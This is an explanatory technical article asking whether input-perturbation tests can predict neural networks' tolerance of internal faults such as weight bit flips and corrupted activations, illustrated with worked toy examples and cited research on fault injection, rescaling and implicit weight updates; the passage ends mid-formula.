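# Can input perturbations test how neural networks respond to internal faults?

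## What an input test would have to predict

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Some of these numbers are stored in memory and others exist only while the network runs, and both kinds can be corrupted. For example, radiation, a worn memory cell or an attacker can change a stored digit. To measure the harm, engineers usually corrupt some numbers deliberately and count the wrong answers, which is called fault injection. A far more common test changes the input instead, for instance by adding noise to an image or rewording a prompt. Input tests are easy to run, so it would be convenient if their results also predicted the effect of faults inside the network, but whether they do depends largely on what "predict" means.

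### Where a disturbance can enter

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the next layer's inputs. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a network of L layers as f(x) = W_L ρ(W_(L−1) … ρ(W_1 x)), where x is the input, each W is a layer's table of weights, and ρ is the simple function. A common choice for ρ replaces negative numbers with zero.

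A classifier small enough to work by hand shows the parts. Suppose it sorts machine parts into "sound" and "cracked" from two measurements, x1 and x2. Its middle layer computes two activations:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, 2·x2 − x1).

The score for "sound" is h1, the score for "cracked" is 2·h2, and the network outputs the label with the higher score. A sound part that measures (3, 2) gives activations of 4 and 1 and scores of 4 and 2. The prediction margin, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other, is 2. Any of four disturbances can make the network misclassify this part.

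| Place | What changes | h1, h2 | Sound, cracked | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4, 1 | 4, 2 | 2 |
| Input | x2 reads 3 instead of 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 6 | −3 |
| Activation | h1 drops to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | −2 |
| Weight | The −1 that carries x1 into h2 becomes 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 8 | −4 |
| Output | The "cracked" score changes from 2 to 5 after the network has computed it | 4, 1 | 4, 5 | −1 |

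The misread measurement is an input perturbation, and the altered score is an output perturbation. Only the damaged activation and the damaged weight are internal faults. A momentary error in the activation h1 spoils one answer, while the damaged weight is used for every later part until someone reloads the weights.

The literature does not always distinguish input errors from internal faults. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) lists input images, along with neurons and weights, among the places where an experimenter can inject an error. A study that reports "fault injection" may therefore have changed only the network's input.

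### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the table's classifier example, the damaged weight is the fault, the activation of 4 instead of 1 is the error, and the verdict "cracked" on a sound part is the failure.

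A fault need not cause an error, and an error need not cause a wrong answer. When the classifier with the damaged weight receives another sound part, measuring (4, 1), the activation h2 is 2 instead of 0. This is an error, but the scores are 7 and 4 and the answer is still right. If x1 is 0, the damaged weight multiplies zero and has no effect; Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. They stress that many errors never show at the system's boundary, so counting wrong answers understates how much has gone wrong inside.

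The same vocabulary covers disturbances from outside. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) treats adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail, as external faults and distinguishes them from internal faults such as the loss of a neuron. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. If a camera breaks, for example, its bad image is an external fault for the network that receives it. Likewise, a wrong activation in one layer is a wrong input to the next. Later layers process a wrong number in the same way whatever produced it, which is the best reason to hope that input tests also apply to internal faults.

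### Why testers reach for the input

The simplest reason to use an input test is that it can take far fewer runs than testing every internal fault. The effect of a single bit flip, the change of one stored binary digit, can depend on which number it hits, which digit of that number changes, and which input the network is processing. A layer with 10,000 activations of 32 bits each, tested on 1,000 images, allows 320 million different flips. Adding noise at ten strengths to the same images takes 10,000 runs. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) tested every activation flip only for ResNet8, a small image classifier. Its method samples the flips, with more trials at the values where the effect is hard to estimate, and it needed up to 72 times fewer injected flips than an earlier sampling method.

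Simulating the chip as well as the network takes even longer. Ruospo and colleagues cite a seven-layer network that takes about 25 minutes to produce a single answer this way. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, studied a chip design that filters collision data at the Belle II particle physics experiment. Testing its 211,245 signals with one fault per run would have taken about 488 days, even in parallel. They instead put many faults into each run, at a far higher rate than radiation would cause. They accepted that the results would compare parts of the design but not give its true failure rate.

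Outside evaluators of large language models often cannot inject faults. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that developers often restrict them to black-box access, which lets them send queries and read outputs but not see weights or activations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that hides the test questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI has since named four outside assessors, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes terms that vary widely between them. Permission to see weights and activations would still not be enough for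 fault injection, because the tester has to overwrite one or the other and run the network again.

The remaining advantage of input perturbations is that ready-made tests exist. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, call two attacks on images standard benchmarks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller changes of this kind and keeps the total change within a limit. In their usual form, both attacks use gradients computed from inside the network, so someone without access to its internals may not be able to run them.

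Some researchers already use an input test in place of a test of internal faults. In *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks*, Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) compared a network of learned logic gates with a conventional low-precision network, both meant for detectors in which radiation flips bits. They claim in the abstract that the logic network is more robust to radiation-induced flips, but in the experiment they flipped only input bits. With about 10% of those bits wrong, accuracy (averaged over the classes) fell from 81% to about 47% for the logic network and from 80% to about 36% for the conventional one. They acknowledge that faults in intermediate activations remain to be tested.

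The logic network received each measurement as 100 yes-or-no thresholds, while the conventional network received it as an 8-bit number. One wrong threshold out of 100 changes little, but flipping the top bit of an 8-bit number changes it by half its range. Some of the logic network's advantage may come from this encoding, and that part would not protect against faults in the gates behind it.

### Four claims under one sentence

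Suppose a team knows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses under an input test. It wants to predict the loss under a fault model, which specifies what goes wrong inside the network, where, when, how strongly and for how long. "The input test predicts fault tolerance" can mean four different things, and each needs its own statistical test.

It can mean that the average losses are equal, or differ by no more than an agreed amount called the equivalence margin. With a margin of 2 points, an average loss of 10 points under noise would imply an average loss of between 8 and 12 under faults. An engineer who has to certify that a component stays above some accuracy needs this claim. Averages can still be a poor guide to any one network. When Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small digit classifier five times and set 40% of its weights to zero, mean accuracy was 70%, with a standard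 deviation of 31 points.

A more modest claim is that the two tests rank models in the same order. Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, each classify 92% of images correctly. Under noise, A loses 5 points and B loses 12. Under random bit flips in the weights, A loses 20 and B loses 45. A loses less in both tests, so the noise test is good enough for someone who only has to choose between them. But if the specification allows a loss of 15 points, both models pass the noise test and both would exceed the limit in service. Multiplying the noise losses by four would come close for both models, but finding that factor requires injecting faults, and it may not hold at another noise level or flip rate. Similar average losses under the two tests don't guarantee the same order either. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, two models have to differ by more than 4 points under the input test for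 their order under faults to be certain to match. The comparison by Bileska and colleagues depends on at least this ranking claim being true.

An input test can pick out doubtful images for a human to check only if the same images fail under the input change and the internal fault. Similar average accuracy doesn't show this. Noise might break images 1 to 10 of a hundred and a weight fault images 51 to 60, so both would lower accuracy by 10 points although no image fails twice. Two unrelated sets of ten would share one image on average by chance. A strong change to an input can also change the right answer, whereas a weight fault leaves the image as it was. Galloway and colleagues used an attack that pushed each digit in a photograph towards the next one. At high strength the classifier's accuracy was zero, but its answers were perfectly regular, and they concluded that the altered images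 had become genuine examples of the other digit.

The most important claim for safety is that the input test gives an upper bound on the damage from faults. The test can do this without matching the average damage or ranking the networks correctly. For example, a test so harsh that every network loses 60 points might bound the damage even though it couldn't rank the networks. But the bound has to cover rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials of random bit flips in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2%) its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, passed the threshold for catastrophic failure. At that rate, a tester who runs ten trials has a 59% chance of seeing no catastrophic failures. An input test that matched the typical trial would also miss these failures and set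 the bound too low.

### Predicting fault tolerance and improving it

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults will occur and their likely effects, from fault tolerance, which avoids failures when faults occur. An input test that forecasts well may not help train a network to tolerate faults.

There is reason to expect some correlation between the two kinds of test, because Tsai and colleagues show that every later layer multiplies an error by its own weights, so large weights can enlarge an error from either source. But a shift in the inputs is first multiplied by weights, while a shift in the weights is first multiplied by activations. In the parts classifier, shifting both measurements by up to 0.1 moves each activation by at most 0.3, because the sizes of its incoming weights, 2 and 1, add up to 3. Shifting every weight in the output layer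 by up to 0.1 moves each score by at most 0.5, because the activations for the part measuring (3, 2) add up to 5. Training can reduce sensitivity to the inputs without making the activations smaller.

Experiments with adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to make it fail, suggest that this happens. Tsai and colleagues trained small digit classifiers against either input changes or weight changes, then attacked inputs and weights together. Each classifier did about as well as an ordinary one, or worse, under the kind of change it had not been trained on. Dangarikar and Merkel found that their adversarially trained classifiers kept about 90% accuracy or more on attacked images but lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones as the share of weights stuck at zero grew. The evidence for this earlier loss is thin because it comes from five runs with very large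 variation, and Dangarikar and Merkel claim only the direction of the effect.

None of this rules out a correlation across models, but the correlation may not hold for a model that is later trained against noise. Suppose ten ordinary classifiers rank in the same order by noise loss and by loss under weight faults. Among them, A loses 5 points under noise and 20 under faults, while B loses 12 and 45. B's developers then train it against noise, and its noise loss falls to 4 points while its fault loss rises to 50. The correlation among the original ten is unchanged, but a buyer who now picks B over A for its lower noise loss gets a model that loses 50 points under faults instead of 20.

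The same caution applies to the detector study. Bileska and colleagues also trained their logic network on randomly flipped input bits, which raised its accuracy at 10% input corruption from about 47% to 72%. This result does not show whether the training would help against a flipped bit inside the circuit.

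## When an altered input and an internal fault have the same effect

An input perturbation and an internal fault have the same effect if they lead to identical activations at some point in the network and everything after that point is intact. In a single layer, every input change has a matching weight fault, but the match usually holds for only one input at a time. Many faults have no matching input change.

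### From an input change to a weight change

Leave out the layer's nonlinear function for now. The layer then turns an input x into Wx, where each row of the table W holds the weights for one output. If a tester adds a change d to the input, the output becomes W(x + d) = Wx + Wd. If a fault adds ΔW to the weights instead, the output becomes (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW x. The two agree when ΔW x = Wd, and this weight change meets the condition:

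ΔW = (W d) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of x. The product (Wd)xᵀ is a table with the i-th entry of Wd times the j-th entry of x in row i and column j. Multiplying that table by x gives Wd times ‖x‖², so dividing by ‖x‖² leaves Wd.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let x be (1, 1), so the output is (1, 2). Raising the first input by 0.1 changes the output to (1.1, 2). In the formula, Wd is (0.1, 0) and ‖x‖² is 2, so ΔW has the rows (0.05, 0.05) and (0, 0). With the weights W + ΔW and the original input, the first output is 1.05 + 0.05 = 1.1 and the second is still 2.

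When the same layer receives the input (1, −1), the weight change adds 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so the output stays at (1, −2). Raising the first input by 0.1 still gives (1.1, −2). At (2, 2), the weight change adds 0.2, twice as much as the input change. The formula guarantees a match only at the input x used in it. In this example, the two changes have the same effect whenever the two input values add up to 2, and different effects otherwise.

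*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proves this formula as Lemma 2 in an appendix, to support a method for spotting a language model's wrong answers. The method adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The noise changes the activations that reach the model's last block of layers, and the formula converts that change into a change in one of the block's weight tables. The conversion is exact for one weight table and one list of activations, but for the whole model the paper claims only an approximation that holds for small changes.

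Other weight changes also match the input change at x. In the example, raising only the top-left weight from 1 to 1.1 also gives (1.1, 2) at the input (1, 1). This fault does match the input change at (1, −1), but at (2, 1) it adds 0.2 instead of 0.1. An input test at x therefore can't distinguish between these faults, which can behave quite differently on other inputs.

The formula gives the smallest matching weight change, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). In the example, this norm is about 0.07, compared with 0.1 for the single damaged weight. In general, it equals the length of Wd divided by the length of x, so doubling the layer's input x halves the weight change needed to match a given d.

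An error in a layer's biases can have the same effect as a fixed shift in its inputs, whatever those inputs are. Biases are constants that many layers add to their weighted sums, so that the output is Wx + b. Because W(x + d) + b = Wx + (b + Wd), shifting every input by d has the same effect as adding Wd to the biases. If a sensor always reads 0.1 too high on the first measurement, the example layer behaves as if its first bias had risen by 0.1. An engineer whose fault model includes only bias errors of this kind in the first layer can test them by shifting the inputs, provided that some d gives the required Wd.

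### Noise in place of a chosen change

Testers usually add random noise rather than a chosen d. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression*, needed to relate noise on inputs to noise on weights because their method evolves formulas, which have no clearly defined weights to disturb. Their proof rests on one rearrangement, for a weight w with an error ε and an input x:

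(w + ε) x = w (x + x ε / w)

A 10% error in a weight has the same effect as a 10% error in the input it multiplies. With a weight of 3 and an input of 2, both 3.3 × 2 and 3 × 2.2 give 6.6. If the weight error is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the size of the weight, the matching input error is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the size of the input.

The proof covers a single weighted sum, but most layers send each input to many sums, and the equivalence can then fail. Suppose an input of 2 feeds two outputs, and noise raises its weight for one by 10% and lowers its weight for the other by 10%. The input would have to be both 2.2 and 1.8 to imitate these errors. Input noise can reproduce weight noise across a whole layer in this way only if all the weights on the same input are wrong by the same proportion.

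Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, replace weight noise with bias noise. They add the same random number ε to all the weights of one unit (one of the layer's weighted sums and its nonlinear function). This raises the unit's sum by ε times the total of its inputs, as would a bias error of that size. To use one range of bias noise for all samples, they assume that the inputs' total is similar from sample to sample. If the total is 6 for one sample and 12 for another, an ε of 0.01 is equivalent to a bias error of 0.06 for the first and 0.12 for the second.

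The shared ε is the stronger assumption. Suppose a unit has 4,096 equal inputs, and each weight gets a separate error drawn from the same range, between zero and a fixed limit. The average rise in the sum is the same as with a shared ε, but high and low errors partly cancel out, so the spread around the average is 64 times smaller (the square root of 4,096). Radiation that flips bits at random positions doesn't add the same amount to every weight of a unit, so bias noise of this kind is a poor model of it.

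In their experiments, Liu and colleagues approximate the bias noise by adding noise to activations. They keep the same noise for all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a generated answer. This choice matters for fault testing because fixed noise resembles a lasting fault, such as a corrupted bias, while fresh noise for each token would resemble a series of momentary errors.

### Faults that no input can reproduce

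To imitate a weight fault by altering the input, a tester needs an input change d for which Wd equals ΔW x, but such a d may not exist. If W has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second output is always twice the first. At the input (1, 1), the outputs are 2 and 4. A fault that raises the first weight in the second row from 2 to 2.5 changes them to 2 and 4.5. No input change can do the same with the original weights, because any input that keeps the first output at 2 also keeps the second at 4.

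A layer with more outputs than inputs always has some combinations of output values that no input can produce. With two inputs and three outputs, for example, the possible results form at most a plane in three-dimensional space. Input noise moves the result within that plane. A fault that alters one of the three outputs will usually move the result off the plane, and adding more input noise or running more trials won't reproduce that effect.

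The parts classifier from the previous section has two inputs and two activations, and altering its inputs can have the same effect as the damaged weight. The damage adds x1 to the sum for h2, which is normally 2·x2 − x1, and does not change the sum for h1, 2·x1 − x2. An intact classifier would compute the same activations if the first measurement were too high by x1/3 and the second by 2·x1/3. For the sound part measuring (3, 2), the altered input is (4, 4), which gives activations of 4 and 4. For the part measuring (4, 1), it is about (5.33, 3.67), which gives 7 and 2.

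So one fault corresponds to a different input change for each part, and that change grows with x1. A noise test that draws measurement errors from the same range for every part would therefore overstate the fault's effect on parts with a small x1 or understate it on parts with a large x1.

Even when an altered input can reproduce a fault's effect, the change needed may be far larger than a reasonable test allows. If a fault sets the activation h1 to zero for the part measuring (3, 2), the activations are 0 and 1. The nearest input that produces them in an intact classifier is about (0.33, 0.67), so the measurements would have to be wrong by about 2.67 and 1.33. A test that allows errors of up to 0.1 will never reproduce this fault's effect.

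### Later layers and ReLU

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can hide differences between the effects of an altered input and a fault. If the altered input leads to a sum of −1 and the fault to a sum of −5, the activation is zero in both cases, so later layers receive the same value.

Input changes also can't reproduce faults that make a ReLU's output negative, such as a flipped sign bit that turns an activation of 4 into −4. Valid inputs can't produce very large activations either. If both measurements lie between 0 and 10, h1 can't exceed 20, but in the standard 32-bit format, one flipped bit in the exponent can turn 4 into about 7 × 10¹⁹. No test with valid measurements will show how later layers respond to such a number.

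Depth adds another restriction. A fault in the tenth layer would be easy to imitate if the tester could set that layer's incoming activations freely, but an input test can only deliver activations that some real input produces after passing through nine layers, so input changes often can't imitate every weight fault there. The reverse is possible for a given input, as long as the layer's original incoming activations are not all zero, because the formula converts any change in those activations into a weight change with the same effect on the layer's output.

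The effect of a small input change also doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large one, because ReLU units switch on and off. The network responds in proportion to the change as long as no unit switches. For the part measuring (4, 1), the sum for h2 is −2, so h2 is zero. Raising x2 by 0.5 brings the sum to −1 and leaves h2 at zero. Raising x2 by 2 brings the sum to 2, which makes h2 as large as it is under the damaged weight.

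Liew and colleagues also use their local approximation to limit how much input noise can raise the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error would react to a small change in each weight. They show that the increase is at most the size of the matching weight change times the largest curvature, where curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Their argument assumes that the gradient is close to zero before the noise is added.

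Given this result, a tester who sees a strong reaction to input noise can conclude that the model is sensitive to at least one pattern of weight changes, but a weak reaction doesn't rule out such sensitivity. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one pattern and 1 for another. If the noise corresponds to a change of 0.1 in the second pattern, the gradient rises by 0.1, but a fault of the same size in the first pattern would raise it by 10.

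### Two error bounds that share most of their factors

When no altered input has exactly the same effect as an internal fault, we can still compare the largest error each could cause. Tsai and colleagues do this for a four-layer network in which each input can change by up to e_x and each weight in the second layer by up to e_2. They trace the largest possible error from layer to layer.

The input error can change a sum in the first layer by at most e_x ‖W1‖, where ‖W1‖ is the ∞-norm of the weight matrix W1, which is the largest total of absolute values in any row. The nonlinear function must not enlarge the error, a condition that ReLU satisfies.

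In the second layer, the perturbed weights Ŵ2 multiply the incoming error by at most ‖Ŵ2‖. The weight errors also add something of their own, because each of them multiplies an activation from the first layer. Their contribution is at most e_2 ‖z1‖, where z1 is the list of first-layer activations without any disturbance. This norm is a different one, the plain sum of absolute values (the 1-norm). No sum in the second layer can therefore move by more than

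e_x ‖Ŵ2‖ ‖W1‖ + e_2 ‖z1‖

The third and fourth layers are intact and affect both terms in the same way. To bound the change in the margin between two labels, Tsai and colleagues multiply the whole expression by ‖W3‖ and by the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels' last-layer weights.

The input term and the weight term can still change independently. In this example, the network's input is (1, 1), e_x = 0.1 and e_2 = 0.05. W2 has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the last two layers pass their inputs on unchanged, so the later factors are 1 and 2. The scores are 4 and 2, so the margin is 2. With errors of 0.05 in both weights of a row, ‖Ŵ2‖ is at most 2.1. The table compares two versions of the first layer that produce the same activations for this input.

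| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W1 | (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| ‖W1‖ | 4 | 2 |
| Activations z1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Input term, e_x ‖Ŵ2‖ ‖W1‖ | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Weight term, e_2 ‖z1‖ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bound on the loss of margin | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| Largest loss that can occur | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Version A computes each activation by subtracting 1 from 3, so input errors of opposite sign add up. Version B gets the same activation from a single input. Halving ‖W1‖ halves the input term but doesn't change the weight term. Adversarial training could have a similar effect.

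The input term is the same for every input, but the weight term grows with the activations. The same weight error can therefore disrupt the output more for an input that produces strong activations than for one that produces weak activations, even if both inputs tolerate the same amount of noise.

The bound can overstate how much errors reduce the margin. For version A, the bound on the loss is 2.08, which is more than the margin itself, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer. But the worst combination of permitted errors reduces the margin by only 1.6, so the answer is always right. The bound is too high because it assumes the largest error at every step, and those errors can't all occur together. Random errors would usually reduce the margin much less than the worst combination does.

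The looseness of the bound varies from case to case. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derive bounds for weight errors alone in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. For errors of up to e in the last layer's weights, the margin changes by at most 2e times the sum of the activations that enter that layer. In the parts classifier, errors of up to 0.1 move each score for the part measuring (3, 2) by at most 0.5, so the margin changes by at most 1. The margin falls by the full 1 if all the weights for "sound" fall by 0.1 and all those for "cracked" rise by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in a single weight lowers it by at most 0.4. Two networks with equal bounds can therefore differ widely in the actual damage.

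Both sets of bounds require a limit on how much each weight can change. An engineer may be able to state that limit for rounding errors or slight drift in an analogue chip. But a flipped exponent bit can change a weight by many orders of magnitude, and a limit large enough to cover that change makes the bounds useless.

### Prompts as implicit weight changes

The formula for a single layer has a counterpart in language models. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding text to a prompt can have the same effect as changing a model's weights. The paper studies the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes the result for each token.

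Consider one token in a prompt. Let a be the attention layer's output for that token when a certain passage is missing from the prompt, and a + d its output when the passage is present. The MLP's first weight table W turns the second of these into W(a + d). With the passage still missing, the MLP would compute the same thing if its weights changed by

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the earlier formula with a in place of x. If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the passage changes the attention output from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the matching weight change again has the rows (0.05, 0.05) and (0, 0). Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because adding the passage gives the same result as changing the weights would, but the stored weights stay the same.

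The theorem assumes only that the attention output a is not zero and that the layer can accept a token both with and without the extra text. The attention layer can work in any way internally, and another kind of layer that combines information across tokens could replace it. Dherin and colleagues also prove that the theorem's weight change is the smallest one that gives the MLP's nonlinear function exactly the same sums. This change has no effect on inputs at right angles to a, which is why the weight change in the first example did nothing at (1, −1).

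Real transformer blocks complicate this because they have skip connections, which carry a block's input past some of its layers and add it back later. A change in W alone can't reproduce what these connections carry, so the matching update must also change a bias. The original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and its skip connections differed from the standard design. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and every block, with standard skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. The extended result holds for any two lists of numbers that could enter the MLP, so it should also cover a reworded prompt, with one list for each wording.

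Both groups checked the algebra on small models trained on linear regression, where the prompt contains examples of an unknown linear rule and the model must apply it to a new case. Dherin and colleagues compared the block outputs of a 10-layer transformer under two conditions, one with the full prompt and one with the examples removed and the matching weight changes made. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour also found a close match in a five-layer model, for a single step of text generation. These checks confirm the derivation, but neither group tested a model trained on language or injected a hardware fault.

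The main obstacle to using a prompt test in place of a fault test is that the update depends on the token. Each token has its own a and d, so the same added passage corresponds to a different weight change for each token, whereas a damaged weight is the same for all of them. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the many updates with a single fixed one, fitted to between 1 and 100 sample tokens in a one-block model. With more samples, the fixed update came closer to the full prompt's effect on 100 held-out tokens, but it remained an approximation.

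Here too, changing the input can't reproduce every internal fault. A flipped bit in one entry of W changes only one of the sums computed with W. In most transformers the MLP's first layer has several times as many outputs as inputs, so in general no attention output would change that sum alone. Prompts can't produce every attention output either, because they are built from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Rewording a prompt a thousand times samples a thousand implicit weight changes for each token, and a single-bit fault in W may not resemble any of them.

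## Why identical outputs can hide different fault tolerance

Testing a network on every possible input would still not show how well it tolerates internal faults, because two networks can give the same output for every input and react differently to the same fault. An input test depends only on the function the network computes, so both networks get the same result. This applies to random noise and to attacks that follow the gradient with respect to the input, because identical functions have identical gradients.

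### Rescaling a hidden unit

Suppose two networks each have one input x and one hidden unit. The plain network computes ReLU(x), with both weights equal to 1. The rescaled network computes 0.1 ReLU(10x), with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the outgoing weight cancels this. At x = 1 both networks output 1, but the hidden activation is 1 in the plain network and 10 in the rescaled one.

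| Fault, at x = 1 | Change in plain output | Change in rescaled output |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation rises by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Outgoing weight rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Incoming weight rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Outgoing weight rises by 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either weight drops to 0 | −1 | −1 |

The plain network reacts ten times as strongly as the other network to the activation error, but a tenth as strongly to the error in the outgoing weight. The fault model therefore determines which network tolerates faults better, and no input test can reveal the difference.

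As the last two rows show, setting a weight to zero or changing it by a fixed percentage harms both networks equally. Rescaling makes a predictable difference only for faults of fixed absolute size.

Bit flips in fixed-point numbers are faults of this kind, because each bit has a fixed value. Flipping the bit worth 0.5 changes a weight by 0.5, whether the weight was 0.1 or 1. In floating-point formats, the effect of flipping an exponent bit depends on the stored number in a less regular way. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1 into infinity but turns 2 into zero, so rescaling can matter there too.

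Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, use this property to protect image classifiers. They multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divide by it after reading them. With a constant of 4, a weight of 0.1 is stored as 0.4, and a bit flip that changes the stored value by 0.5 causes an error of only 0.125 after the division. The constant can't be too large, because the stored weights must still fit the number format.

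An 8-bit version of ResNet50 classified 72.26% of images correctly without faults. When each stored bit was flipped with a probability of 1 in 10,000, accuracy over ten runs averaged 14.38% with each layer's largest weight scaled to 1.0, and 68.80% with it scaled to 1.97. Apart from rounding, the two versions compute the same function, so an input test would find almost no difference between them.

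Language models allow similar changes. Attention compares tokens using the product of two weight tables, the query and key weights. As *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out, multiplying one table by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the same kind of rescaling for other pairs of weight tables, including a pair in the MLP of Llama-style models.

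*Rotated Robustness* reports evidence from actual bit flips. It applies matching rotations to a language model's activations and weights, which spreads the influence of the most sensitive activations over many others. In exact arithmetic, each layer still computes the same result. The unprotected OPT-125M trials described earlier produced failures, but the 1,000-trial experiments with this method produced none in the tested models. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

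### Duplicating a hidden unit

Rescaling can't change how a network responds to a unit stuck at zero, but networks with identical outputs can still differ in that response. The duplicated network, 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(x), agrees with the plain network on every input but has two hidden units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5. For any positive x, losing one hidden unit removes the whole output of the plain network and half the output of the duplicated one.

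The second unit can also fail. Suppose each hidden unit fails independently with a probability of 1%. The plain network loses its whole output 1% of the time. The duplicated network loses half its output 1.98% of the time and all of it 0.01% of the time. Both networks lose 1% of their output on average. Duplication makes errors less likely if half the output is enough for a correct answer, but more likely otherwise.

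Engineers have long duplicated neurons to protect networks from faults. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) describes an older algorithm that removes the least important neurons and duplicates the most important ones. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) finds that duplicating only the important neurons is more efficient than duplicating all of them. A tester who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a developer has duplicated neurons.

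### How far the two sensitivities can diverge

The rescaling example is one case of a general result. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) call two sets of weights "observationally equivalent" if both give the same prediction for every input. They show that, in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, multiplying all the hidden layer's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing all its outgoing weights by α always produces weights that are observationally equivalent to the originals.

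The transformation changes the curvature of the network's error around a minimum. The curvature shrinks by a factor of α² along the incoming weights and grows by the same factor along the outgoing weights. Dinh and colleagues prove that, if the curvature is not zero to begin with, choosing a suitable α can raise its largest value above any given limit.

In the example, let the correct output at x = 1 be 1 and the error be half the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output. The largest curvature is then the sum of the two squared weights, which is 2 for the plain network and 100.01 for the rescaled one.

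Dinh and colleagues asked whether low curvature explains why trained networks do well on new data. They objected to this explanation because curvature can change while the predictions stay the same. Their objection also applies to fault testing for small weight errors, but not for large bit flips.

In *Synaptic balancing*, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) consider errors in activations instead. They study recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into each other over time, with ReLU or a similar function. They divide everything a unit receives by some factor and multiply everything it sends out by the same factor, which preserves the network's output for every input sequence. In one demonstration, two such networks with two hidden units each produce identical outputs until Stock and colleagues add noise to the hidden units. This rescaling never changes how the network responds to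 noise in its inputs, a response they call "intrinsic to the function being computed".

They also work out which factors make the hidden activity least sensitive to noise. Each connection between hidden units is assigned a value, which for ReLU is its squared weight times the share of the time that the sending unit is active. Sensitivity is lowest when, for each unit, the values of the incoming connections have the same total as those of the outgoing connections.

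For example, suppose two units are always active and connect to each other with weights of 10 and 0.1. The squares of these weights add up to 100.01. Rescaling can change both weights to 1, which keeps their product at 1 and reduces the sum of their squares to 2. The input-output behaviour stays the same.

### A theorem on input noise and weight noise

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive exact formulas for both kinds of noise. Their theorems cover networks that multiply an input x by a weight table W1 and then by a second, W2, with no nonlinear function between them. The theorems also assume that the weights give the lowest possible squared error on the training data. The noise must average zero and affect each number independently, with the same variance throughout the input or a weight table.

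If the input noise has variance σ², the expected error is

(σ²/2) ‖W2 W1‖² + a constant,

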